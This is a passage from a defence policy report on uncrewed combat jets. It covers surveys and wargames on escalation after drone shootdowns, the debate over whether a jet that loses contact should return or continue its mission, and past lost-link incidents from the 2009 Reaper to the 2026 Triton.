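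The cause of the difference is less clear. The crewed version of the story included four deaths, so the game could not separate the effect of having people on board from the effect of killing them. The aircraft also differed in price (about $17 million for the Liberty and just over $4 million for the Predator), although the teams that lost the Liberty talked about its crew and never its cost. One player called the Predator "mostly disposable". Another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify sending special forces or bombing the wreckage. A new combat jet carrying secret AI software could well be that sensitive.

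### The surveys

The same article reports a survey of 158 US military officers that tested the effect of losing an aircraft separately from the effect of losing a life. The scenario was the shootdown of either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

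The dissertation gives detailed figures from an earlier survey in which 78 officers considered the same five responses to the loss of a U-2 or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace.

| What the rival shot down | Officers asked | Chose a show of force | Chose a limited airstrike | Chose either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 21 | 5 | 12 | 81% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 19 | 8 | 5 | 68% |
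| U-2, pilot rescued | 19 | 4 | 6 | 53% |
| Global Hawk, no pilot | 19 | 3 | 4 | 37% |

The officers' responses differed greatly between the case where the pilot died and the case where the aircraft was a drone. Between the rescued-pilot and drone cases, the difference was only three officers, too few to show that having no pilot aboard matters when nobody has died. The dissertation's survey of 1,609 members of the American public gives better evidence on that point. About 36 per cent chose a show of force or an airstrike when the pilot had been rescued, compared with 20 per cent when the aircraft was a drone.

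The surveys are evidence of a tendency toward restraint, but four of the 19 officers who considered the lost drone wanted an airstrike. In a real crisis, the officer advising the president might share their view.

### Drones as signals of resolve

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a different case for uncrewed aircraft in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). Much of the theory of threats holds that a government must sacrifice or risk something to be believed, because a government that is bluffing will not. Sending soldiers to a border is convincing partly because they could die there. Drones put no crew at risk, so by this reasoning threats made with them should not be believed.

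Zegart answers that in a long conflict an opponent mainly doubts whether a government will keep fighting. A government that loses only machines can fight for years, so its threat to do so is more believable. She adds that drones can make punishment more certain and precise, and shift more of a war's burden onto the side without them. Her evidence includes a survey of 259 foreign military officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. She concludes from it that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed.

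If Zegart is right, a government could show resolve by keeping drones in the air instead of moving troops. One of the wargame teams did much the same when it lost a Predator and responded by flying another mission. Her argument also concerns the kind of aircraft this report covers. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* explains that she was writing about next-generation drones, which are essentially uncrewed fighter jets, not Predators and Reapers.

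But she expects the advantage to arise when a state with armed drones confronts one without them. On a border where both sides have uncrewed jets, both can keep flying, so the flights show little about either side's resolve. Flights that do demonstrate resolve also give the neighbour a stronger reason to stop them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that drone incidents matter little.

Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto reached a less favourable conclusion about armed drones in counterterrorism. In their abstract, reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they argue that drones inflict heavy harm on an enemy but make it harder to communicate clear threats and promises of restraint. The problem may be smaller between governments, which have embassies and hotlines that terrorist groups lack. But the problem returns when a jet loses contact, because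 the jet's flight path may signal something its government never meant.

### The neighbour may be quicker to shoot

In these experiments, the side that loses the aircraft shows the restraint. Lin-Greenberg also tested the other side's decision, and those results are closer to what happens when a jet strays over a border.

One study presented 78 officers with a scenario in which an enemy attack aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East. Similar aircraft had approached five times in the past week, but this one had come closer and was not answering its radio. Half the officers were told it was a crewed Su-25 and half that it was a remotely piloted Shahed 129. When asked for the strongest response they thought appropriate, 20 of the 39 officers in the drone group chose to shoot the aircraft down, compared with 4 of the 39 in the crewed jet group. Among 303 members of the public,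 the figures were 36 per cent for the drone and 9 per cent for the crewed jet.

The seven wargame teams faced a similar problem, with an attack aircraft half an hour from an air base. The three teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a pilot who was lost, was defecting or had a broken radio. Teams facing a drone were more likely to assume an attack. They often skipped steps such as warning shots, and a fighter pilot on one team pointed out that nobody was on board to see them.

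One team asked whether the drone might be lost or malfunctioning. It decided to contact the Katunian government, but noted that it had little time to wait for an answer. Even a prompt answer might not have helped. In a separate exercise about planning a reconnaissance flight, players on one team favoured a drone because the United States could deny involvement if it was lost. Officers who think of drones this way are unlikely to trust a rival that reports a malfunction. If half of all intrusions are deliberate and every government blames a malfunction, hearing that explanation leaves the chance that an intrusion was deliberate at one in two. Being able to deny involvement easily therefore helps a government play down a loss, but also makes it harder for others to believe a true report of a lost link.

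### Fewer escalations per incident, but more incidents

Governments may also fly more often when losing an aircraft costs less. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making force look less risky. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called the effect a moral hazard and said he expected more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

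The trade-off is simple to write down. If N is the number of incidents in a year and p is the chance that any one of them escalates, the expected number of escalations is

E = N × p.

Suppose crewed patrols along a border produce ten incidents a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of escalating. The expected number of escalations, E, is then 0.4 a year. Now suppose uncrewed jets halve the chance to 2 per cent but fly more often, which raises the number of incidents to 30. E rises to 0.6, even though each incident is less likely to escalate. If the number of incidents only doubled, E would stay at 0.4.

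Nobody knows whether states would fly more often with uncrewed aircraft, and the experiments give only hints. When Lin-Greenberg asked the seven teams to plan a reconnaissance flight along Katunia's border, six sent only a drone. The seventh also sent a crewed plane, partly because it thought Katunia would be less willing to fire at a plane with a crew. But every team had to send something, so the exercise measured which aircraft they preferred and could not show whether having drones would make them fly more often. In a survey about a raid on a chemical weapons laboratory, 77 per cent of the public approved of using drones when success was likely, compared with 61 per cent for crewed aircraft. The chance of success affected approval more than the type of aircraft did.

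The officers' answers can be combined to estimate what might follow a single intrusion. For a crewed jet, the chance of a shootdown was 10 per cent and the chance of a retaliatory strike after a pilot's death was 57 per cent, which gives about 6 per cent for both. For a drone, the figures were 51 and 21 per cent, which gives about 11 per cent. By this estimate, a drone's intrusion is nearly twice as likely to lead to a strike, even if drones fly no more missions than crewed jets. The estimate is rough because it combines answers about an armed intruder with answers about an unarmed aircraft in international airspace, where the owner had a much better case for retaliating. It also depends on the answers of four officers. In the wargame, no team struck back over a drone, and using that result would reduce the drone's figure to zero.

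Counting escalations also gives a strike on one missile site the same weight as a war. Lin-Greenberg answers the moral hazard concern partly by arguing that drone incidents stop sooner. He writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", in a passage quoted in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Shooting down a drone is harsher than a protest but milder than killing a pilot, so a government may stop there. More incidents could then do less total harm. This is plausible for the first few losses, but Lin-Greenberg also expects countries to lose patience after repeated attacks, especially if their fleets are small, so escalation may become more likely as incidents mount.

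In a response to Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, Lucas Schleusener argues that remote systems change what leaders see and what the public feels and, without reform, will erode the accountability that makes a democracy's use of force legitimate. Voters who don't demand revenge for a lost drone may also not ask why it was near the border.

### Conditions the experiments left out

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drone operations are less likely to escalate into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. According to the New Books Network description, his findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued. The experiments cannot support a claim that strong, because all the wargame players were Americans with military backgrounds and none had to answer to voters. Historical cases help, but they have their own weakness,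 because leaders may send drones only where little is at stake. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies them over disputed waters and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic region.

No version of the scenario involved an aircraft that its owner could not control. The Predator was on an approved mission over friendly territory when Katunia attacked it, which made the United States the injured party. If a jet out of contact crosses a border and is shot down, its owner is at fault and has even less reason to retaliate, so it might show more restraint than in the game. The neighbour is then the injured party and must decide whether more aircraft are coming. The intruder experiments involved a similar decision, but they described the drone as remotely piloted. None tested whether officers would hold their fire if the rival announced that it had lost control of its aircraft.

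The drones in the experiments also never fired a weapon. If an uncrewed jet kills soldiers across the border or collides with a crewed fighter sent to intercept it, the jet's lack of a pilot does nothing to calm the other government. Lin-Greenberg's own account of anger would predict a harsh response.

His theory also covers drones that replace crewed aircraft, whereas the US Air Force intends its collaborative combat aircraft to fly alongside crewed ones. A neighbour that fires at such a formation may hit the crewed jet.

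## Whether an aircraft should continue its mission after losing contact

Before an uncrewed jet takes off, planners must decide whether it will return to base or continue its mission if it loses contact. US Air Force leaders have not given a consistent answer. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for ‘tethered’ and ‘untethered’ CCA drone operations*, Major General Evan Dertien, who ran the service's test centre, asked in March 2023 whether the software should take the aircraft home or move it somewhere it could reconnect. He left the question open. In September 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that armed collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) needed tight control and would return to base by default if they lost communications, according to Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024). He conceded that this "takes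 them out of the fight".

Kendall has since left office, and recent tests are compatible with either choice. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a fighter pilot giving high-level directions to a CCA, which keeps a human close by. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the US Navy loaded an MQ-20 Avenger drone with a plan of what to do and when, and the drone carried it out. A jet that carries its whole plan on board can follow it without communicating. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CCA flew in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics using Hivemind, a piloting program that Ceder describes as able to fly drones when satellite navigation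 is unavailable and communication with the pilot is compromised.

### The case for carrying on

Supporters of continuing the mission expect links to fail in any serious war. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Andrew Metrick of CNAS as saying that forces should take such failures as a given. *The Tactical C2 Imperative* (Longstreet, 2026) reports that Russian jammers in Ukraine have repeatedly disrupted datalinks and drone operations, and at times forced Ukrainian units back to voice radio and couriers.

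If every jet turns for home when its link breaks, an enemy can defeat them all by jamming alone. CSIS imagines 10 crewed fighters flying with 100 CCA. If an enemy jammed the links and all the CCA went home, it would remove 91 per cent of that formation without firing a shot, and it could do the same the next day. The remaining crews would fight without the aircraft meant to protect them. C4ISRNet reports that Kendall, speaking in 2026 as a former secretary, said the side with CCA was winning heavily in simulations and losing no crewed fighters. He championed the programme, and simulations can make a new weapon look better than it is, but if he is even partly right, more pilots would die if the CCA were sent home.

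Staying in contact also carries a risk, because transmissions reveal an aircraft's position. Caitlin Lee, then at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, makes this argument in Breaking Defense's *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*, where she calls the datalink itself a vulnerability. An air force can keep strengthening the link as the enemy finds new ways to attack it, or let the aircraft make some decisions alone. In one of her examples, a drone flies 200 nautical miles (about 370 km) to look for an anti-aircraft missile battery and reports when it gets back. At 900 km/h, the drone would fly about 25 minutes each way and would not need to transmit. A rule requiring constant contact would make it reveal its position as it approached the battery.

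Lee also thinks that waiting for a human to approve each attack is a disadvantage, especially against an enemy whose machines do not wait. Her position depends on keeping harm to civilians and friendly forces very low, and she acknowledges that the policy questions and the technology's maturity are unresolved.

An enemy can end a jet's mission by jamming alone if the jet is set to return home when it loses contact, but this need not be a permanent advantage. A jammer gives away its position by transmitting, and in wartime it can be bombed, though too late to help the jets that have already gone home.

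Browne and colleagues accept that jamming could force tethered CCA to retreat, and argue that tethering defeats the purpose of buying aircraft that can operate alone. But they do not conclude that the jets should carry on, because they think a confused pilot can recognise the confusion, look for more information and act cautiously, while current software cannot reliably do so. They would buy only enough early CCA for experiments, and invest in datalinks, better controls and crewed fighters. The Air Force's change of mind between 2023 and 2024 was smaller than they suggest, since the generals quoted by DefenseScoop in 2023 wanted aircraft that could fly both tethered and untethered.

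### Making the link harder to break

The choice of default matters less if the link rarely fails. How easily an enemy can jam it depends largely on distance. Ignoring the direction in which antennas point, the strength of the jamming relative to the friendly signal at the jet's receiver is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²,

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the jet. If the controlling fighter is 20 km away and the jammer is 100 km away, the jammer needs 25 times the fighter's power just to match its signal. Against a satellite 36,000 km up, the same jammer could match the signal with about 1/130,000 of the satellite's power. An antenna that points at the satellite and rejects signals from below recovers much of that difference, but the Hoover Institution still warns that adversaries can jam these weak signals.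 Kendall's demand for a line-of-sight link therefore has a practical advantage beyond keeping a human nearby, because it makes a forced return less likely.

Longstreet, a US Air Force officer writing for the Mitchell Institute in a personal capacity, proposes giving each message several possible routes. Refuelling tankers would carry relay equipment at a safe distance from the enemy, cheap drones would pass messages on inside the contested area, and mobile ground sensors would fill gaps in radar coverage. He estimates that a pair of relay pods for a KC-135 tanker would cost about $500,000, plus up to $800,000 for wiring. His communications plan has four levels, each used when the one before it fails. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail together less than 1 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a powerful jammer near the jet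 could block several routes at once.

Longstreet wants software to reroute messages automatically, while people make the decisions about "lethal or escalatory responses". He does not say what a jet should do when every route has failed. The Mitchell Institute's earlier *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) called for resilient links and "comm-out" plans for operating without communications. No network is reliable enough to replace such plans. Relays also create a new danger if an enemy can insert false messages. The Hoover Institution considers jamming or spoofing inside a largely autonomous swarm more serious than jamming a single drone's satellite link.

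It also matters which human the jet has to stay in contact with. CSIS compared control from a cockpit with control from a command centre across three air campaigns in an imaginary war against an equally capable enemy. It favoured the cockpit for fighter sweeps and attacks on air defences. In one example, a flight leader with two F-35s and eight CCA meets more enemy aircraft than expected and orders the CCA to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back. CSIS favoured the command centre for defending large areas against missiles and for most attacks on supply lines, which require coordination among many forces. A pilot would instead direct the hunt for mobile targets, and a controller on the ground could direct CCA supporting ground troops.

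CSIS recommends testing these arrangements in wargames and large exercises, and does not favour either returning or continuing. Its study assumes a war already a month old in which both sides can still use space and cyber support, so it is of little use for judging what a lone patrol cut off in peacetime should do. But near a disputed border, the jet needs a working link to someone who would receive an order to withdraw. A rule that requires only "contact" is not enough, because the controlling pilot may be cut off from headquarters.

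### The case for requiring contact

Humanitarian organisations have made the fullest case for human control. In a review of the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called for a ban on weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". According to the review, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, supports at least some of the same proposals and wants a binding treaty.

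The Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Human Rights Watch uses "control" to mean both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference matters when a jet loses its communications link. A commander can exercise judgment before take-off by approving a plan, but once the link is lost, the commander has no means of stopping an attack, even after judging that it should stop.

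One argument for requiring contact is that a supervised aircraft is more predictable. The Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch quotes, includes degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and unanticipated situations. These often occur together. An enemy that jams the link may also be feeding the jet false positions or decoys, so a jet that carries on is unsupervised when it is most likely to make a mistake. Unfamiliar conditions can cause errors even without an enemy. Browne and colleagues cite a cancer-detection program whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to a different hospital. Flying home is simpler than fighting, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. The Belfer Center (2025) concludes that progress from the Reaper to CCA prototypes has not removed the need for a human in the loop.

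Contact also lets someone call off an attack. The laws of war require an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Armed forces already use weapons they cannot call back after launch, including cruise missiles that fly for an hour or more, and supporters of continuing the mission can cite these as precedent. But a commander launches a cruise missile after deciding to attack a particular target, and may send a jet on patrol only to look around.

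The remaining argument for requiring contact is that it helps establish who is responsible for an attack. Suppose a jet attacks the wrong target after an hour out of contact. Its commander might say that the plan was sound, and its programmers might say that nobody could have foreseen the conditions. If the rules require a human to approve the attack over a working link, investigators can at least identify who approved it and what that person saw. However, an air force could also assign responsibility without contact, by holding an officer accountable for choosing the setting that let the jet continue. Even with contact, a human may have too little time to exercise real control, as when the Patriot crew had one minute to identify a British Tornado.

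These arguments are about the use of force, and a jet that flies on but cannot fire its missiles would satisfy most of them. That jet could still stray across a border, however, and preventing this requires it to stay in contact or turn for home well before any question of firing arises.

### When the other side can jam

The best default depends partly on how an opponent would respond to it. The four possible cases for a peacetime patrol near a disputed border are as follows.

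| Default after losing contact | Does the opponent jam? | What the jet's owner gets | What the opponent gets | Where the escalation risk lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | No | A supervised patrol, which a link fault may cut short | No relief from the patrol, but a government it can ask to withdraw the jet | Lowest of the four, mainly from a navigation error on the way home |
| Return | Yes | The jet back, but no patrol | A clear sky without firing | In repeated jamming, and in what the owner does about it |
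| Continue | No | A patrol that survives a link fault | Occasionally, a jet that nobody can recall | In a fault that each side may blame on the other |
| Continue | Yes | A patrol that it cannot redirect | A jet that it can remove only by force | Highest, because neither government can stop the jet peacefully |

If the jet returns when it loses contact, the opponent has a strong reason to jam it. Jamming would easily make the patrol leave, and the opponent may repeat it whenever it wants the same result. Over months, this could amount to the jet's owner losing access to the area. But it also gives a nervous air-defence commander something to try before firing a missile. The commander loses that peaceful option if the jet continues its mission after losing contact.

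A cautious opponent that knows the jet will continue its mission after losing contact would not jam the link, because that would leave an armed aircraft near the opponent's territory that its owner could not call back. A default of continuing might therefore prevent some jamming, much like the threats Schelling described, which work by leaving something to chance. But air forces usually keep such settings secret, and an opponent that wrongly expects the jet to turn back may jam it and cause the most dangerous case by mistake. An opponent may also break the link unintentionally while jamming something else.

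A government that wants calm could announce that its aircraft will return by default if they lose contact. This would encourage some jamming, but the neighbour would know what to expect when a jet lost contact. Announcing that they will continue their missions by default would discourage jamming but alarm the neighbour, which would have to plan for armed aircraft that nobody could recall.

### Flying on without firing

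An air force could let a jet that loses contact keep flying but forbid it to fire. This suits reconnaissance, such as Lee's search for a missile battery, because the jet can deliver its findings later. It suits air combat less well. The jet could still act as a decoy or force the enemy to track it, but an enemy that had learned the rule could stop it from firing by jamming its communications. Near a contested border, the rule would prevent an unapproved attack, but the jet might still cross the border without approval.

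Dertien's other option, moving to regain the link, gives up less of the mission than returning to base. A jet could retreat to the last place where it had a good signal and wait there, so a jammer would push the patrol back instead of ending it. The rule would need to limit where the jet may search for a signal, because the clearest line to a relay aircraft might lie closer to the border.

### Firing only at approved targets

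Another compromise lets the jet complete an attack if a human approved the target before contact was lost. US policy already has a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons. The compromise also fits the plans for the first CCA. F-22 and F-35 pilots would designate targets for the missiles that the CCA carry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft First Flights are Imminent, Sources Say*. Under this compromise, a CCA could still fire if the link failed just after a pilot had designated an enemy fighter.

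How safe this is depends on how old the approval is and what kind of target it covers. A radar station will probably be in the same place five minutes later, but an aircraft flying at 900 km/h will be 75 km away. The AI-piloted jet would have to find that aircraft again and recognise it without help. Browne and colleagues cite research in which subtle changes to radar images made recognition software misclassify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64 per cent of the time. Approval for a class of target, such as any missile battery of a certain type, is riskier still, because the software decides which objects belong to that class.

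A ceasefire can also remove the reason for an attack while the target stays in place, and a jet out of contact would not receive the news. Planners could make each approval expire after a few minutes and apply only within a small area. Human Rights Watch has welcomed the Pentagon's requirement that designers limit the area and duration of an autonomous weapon's engagements. Tight limits would work best for an attack already in progress, and would give little freedom to a jet due to spend an hour out of contact.

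### In war and in a tense peace

Most of the case for carrying on assumes a major war. A simple comparison shows why the answer can change in peacetime. Let V be the value of finishing the mission, C the cost of a serious border incident, and q the extra chance of such an incident if the jet carries on after losing contact. Let r be how many times as often contact fails under a return default, because that default attracts more jamming. Continuing is the better choice if

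q × C < r × V.

Suppose that in peacetime a completed patrol has a value of 1, an incident does 1,000 units of harm, and continuing causes one extra incident for every 200 losses of contact. The expected harm from continuing is then 5 per loss of contact, so returning is better unless it attracts more than five times as much jamming. In war, the same jet might be protecting crewed fighters, which could raise the value of its mission to 20. An incident might do only 200 units of harm, because the two sides are already fighting. The expected harm then falls to 1, and continuing is better even if the default has no effect on jamming. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about the technology could choose different defaults because one is thinking of peacetime and the other of war.

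Even in wartime, a jet that has lost contact could widen the conflict by crossing into a neutral country or approaching an enemy's nuclear forces. An air force might therefore let jets continue over the main battle area but make them turn back elsewhere. During a war, it can also respond to jamming by attacking the jammer, which in peacetime could start the fighting.

The United States faced a similar choice with its nuclear bombers in the late 1950s. Under a procedure first called "fail safe" and later "positive control", bombers launched on a warning would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to proceed. They would therefore return if their radios failed or were jammed. American planners accepted that a communications failure might stop a real attack, because a mistaken one would have been catastrophic. Even so, the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security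 Council in April 1958 about American bombers flying towards its territory.

A surprise attack is the hardest case for a return default. An enemy could jam every patrol along a border, wait for the uncrewed jets to turn for home, and then strike. The defenders would still have crewed fighters and ground radars, and jamming on that scale would be a warning. But they would be without many of their aircraft when they most needed them, so in a crisis their commanders would want to set the jets to continue their missions instead. The neighbour would also be growing more nervous, and any jet already out of contact would keep the setting it had when its link failed.

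## What uncrewed aircraft have done after losing contact

Planners' choice of whether an aircraft should return or continue after losing contact matters only if the aircraft follows it. In several of the best-known cases, the aircraft did not. One armed drone flew towards Tajikistan, an uncrewed helicopter flew towards Washington, and a stealth drone ended up in Iran, where it was shown on television.

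These cases make lost-link routines look worse than they are. A drone that loses its link and flies home as planned goes unreported, so nobody can work out from the public cases how often the routines fail. The cases are more useful for learning how the routines fail and what people can do about it. None of the aircraft is known to have had an AI pilot, although outsiders know little about the software in the Russian one.

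### Shooting down a Reaper to keep it out of Tajikistan

Early on 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to U.S. Air Forces Central's same-day statement, *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed US aircraft brought it down in the remote north of the country. The drone hit a mountainside, and the command had no reports of injuries or damage on the ground.

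The statement left out where the Reaper was going and how the other aircraft stopped it. Those details came out almost a year later, when the *New York Times* reported on Pentagon documents disclosed by WikiLeaks. According to the summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, the Reaper was armed and heading for the border with Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control had failed, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield and knocked out the drone's engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute, the Reaper's controller regained the link and deliberately steered the drone into a mountainside.

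Neither account explains why the Reaper kept going. It should have followed its lost-link routine, so something besides the link had probably gone wrong. The routine may never have started, or somebody may have stored a bad route in it.

The Reaper never reached Tajikistan, so the case doesn't show how a neighbour would have reacted. American commanders took the risk seriously enough to destroy their own armed drone. They could do this because they had a fighter within reach, enough time to send it, and control of the airspace where it fired.

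### A helicopter on the way to Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a small uncrewed helicopter, in southern Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, part of the Patuxent River naval air station, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. FlightGlobal reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Fire Scout was programmed to return to base if that happened, but it instead flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

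Navy captain Tim Dunigan put the distance at 23 miles (37 km) in a statement quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The operators regained control of the helicopter by switching to a second ground control station while the aircraft was still about 40 miles from Washington. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that this took about 20 minutes, while IEEE Spectrum, citing the *New York Times*, gives about 30 and adds that the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter.

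The Navy blamed a software fault that had let the helicopter depart from its programmed behaviour, and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register reports that a user's action also contributed. So the helicopter strayed because both the link and the routine for handling a lost link failed. The fault in the routine had gone unnoticed because the routine ran only when the link was lost.

This fault did not involve AI, and better judgement on board might not have prevented it. An AI-piloted jet also needs ordinary code that detects a broken link and starts the right behaviour. If that code fails, the mission autonomy software may carry on as though it were still in contact with its human operator.

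The response on the ground depended on where the aircraft was. The Federal Aviation Administration learned that it belonged to the Navy, and the North American air defence command was also alerted, so both were dealing with an aircraft from their own side. An officer across a disputed border would have had to rely on a rival's word. The second ground station would be just as useful near a border, provided that it did not share the equipment or software that had failed in the first.

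### The stealth drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. AIN (2011), an aviation news service, reported that Iran claimed on 4 December to have shot the drone down along its eastern border. NATO's force in Afghanistan said only that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance drone over western Afghanistan late the previous week. On 8 December Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe.

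It is still unclear whether the RQ-170 strayed into Iran or was sent there. American officials told ABC News that it had been flying for the CIA, but that they did not know exactly where (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*). Other press reports from that month described RQ-170s gathering information on training camps inside Iran. If this one was on such a flight, it crossed the border under orders and lost contact afterwards, and the US government would have had a reason to say it had strayed, to avoid admitting to spying.

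Iran first said it had shot down the drone, but US officials denied this, and the condition of the airframe fits badly with a shootdown. An unnamed Iranian engineer gave another explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan.

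Several American specialists doubted him, citing at least three major technical hurdles that the Iranians would have had to overcome, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) pointed out that the drone's lost-link procedure did not include an automatic landing at its home base, so a false position alone should not have made it land. Aeronautical engineers added that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which an enemy cannot spoof by radio.

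Spoofing an aircraft is possible in principle. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas used false satellite signals to send a small helicopter drone towards the ground in a test at White Sands, New Mexico. But that drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals, which are much easier to imitate than the encrypted ones the US military uses.

American officials, speaking anonymously, blamed a malfunction, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The defence analyst Loren Thompson agreed in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. He reasoned that the drone had an automatic return feature, so if it had not returned, its software or machinery had probably failed. This doesn't rule out the engineer's story, because a drone with a false position could carry out its return routine correctly and still come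 down in the wrong country.

A malfunction is the simpler explanation because it requires no unusual skill from Iran, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Once the drone was on the ground, the United States considered missions to destroy it, according to the headline of the article quoting Thompson. Any such mission would have deliberately sent armed forces into Iran to deal with an aircraft that might have got there by accident.

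### A Russian drone shot down over Ukraine

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is the aircraft most like a CCA to have gone astray in a war. It is the size of a fighter, weighs more than 20 tonnes, and is designed to work with the crewed Su-57. On 5 October 2024, people near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed two vapour trails, then a flash where the trails crossed. Ukrainians soon found the wreckage of an S-70.

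The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* put the scene of the S-70 drone's downing 20 km from the front line and reported that the second trail apparently came from a Su-57. *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024), from the defence news site TWZ, put the scene about 10 miles (16 km) behind Ukrainian lines. TWZ was sure that one Russian aircraft had shot down another but could not confirm that the attacker was a Su-57.

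The cause is inferred, as neither Moscow nor Kyiv had commented officially when the BBC published its account. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and TWZ called a loss of control the best explanation. Fighterbomber, a blogger with good connections in the Russian air force, considered equipment failure, a fault in the drone's "brains" and an enemy takeover as possible causes.

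The main evidence that the drone lost its link is that Russia shot it down. Russia is unlikely to have destroyed one of a handful of prototypes if it could have ordered the drone home. But a failing engine might also have kept the drone from getting home, even with a working link, and Russia would have had the same reason to destroy it before Ukraine and its Western partners could study it.

Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground base to the S-70 drone. If so, the S-70 went out of control while its relay was flying close by. That would point to a risk in the American plan to keep CCA on a short link to a nearby pilot, because the short link would not help if the drone's own receiver or software failed.

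The S-70 seems to have been armed, since people reportedly found parts of a glide bomb in the wreckage. The Russian pilot flew into one of the most heavily defended areas in the world to stop it. Fighterbomber complained that Russia could have lost the escort aircraft as well.

The two countries were already at war, so the shootdown does not show whether a stray jet would start a war. Unlike the Reaper case, though, it suggests that chasing a stray could itself be dangerous. An owner who fears losing secret technology may send a crewed fighter after the aircraft, and if the chase crosses the border, the neighbour will see a second intruder firing a missile over its territory. If the two sides have no radio contact, the neighbour might easily mistake the chase for an attack.

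### When the return routine fails too

A lost-link routine works only if the aircraft can still fly, and faults that cut the link sometimes damage the rest of the aircraft too. According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, all systems on an MQ-1B Predator were working normally in 2011 until lightning broke its satellite link about 60 nautical miles north-east of Jalalabad, Afghanistan. A few later bursts of data showed the drone out of control and falling fast, and investigators presumed it had crashed before completing its return. In June 2015, according to another Air Force report, leaking fuel caught fire in a different Predator and damaged its data link and flight controls, so it could not fly its lost-link route before it crashed.

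A drone that crashes soon after losing its link is less likely to reach a border than one that flies on. It can still cause trouble if nobody knows where it came down, because the government that lost it can't honestly promise a neighbour that it stayed on the right side of the border. In the spring of 2009, two Predators supporting the war in Afghanistan failed to return after losing contact. Searchers recovered the first, which was carrying a Hellfire missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). They never located the second, according to its *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Investigators also did not find the wreck of a Predator that disappeared in September 2017, according to the U.S. Air Force report on that loss.

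The same problem may have arisen in April 2026, just after a temporary ceasefire between the United States and Iran took effect. A US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a large unarmed surveillance drone, was returning to Italy from a patrol over the Persian Gulf. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) reported that the drone transmitted 7400, the transponder code for a lost control link, and then 7700, the code for a general emergency. It descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before its signal disappeared. SOFX, a military news site, quoted an observer who saw the drone turn towards Iran on public flight trackers.

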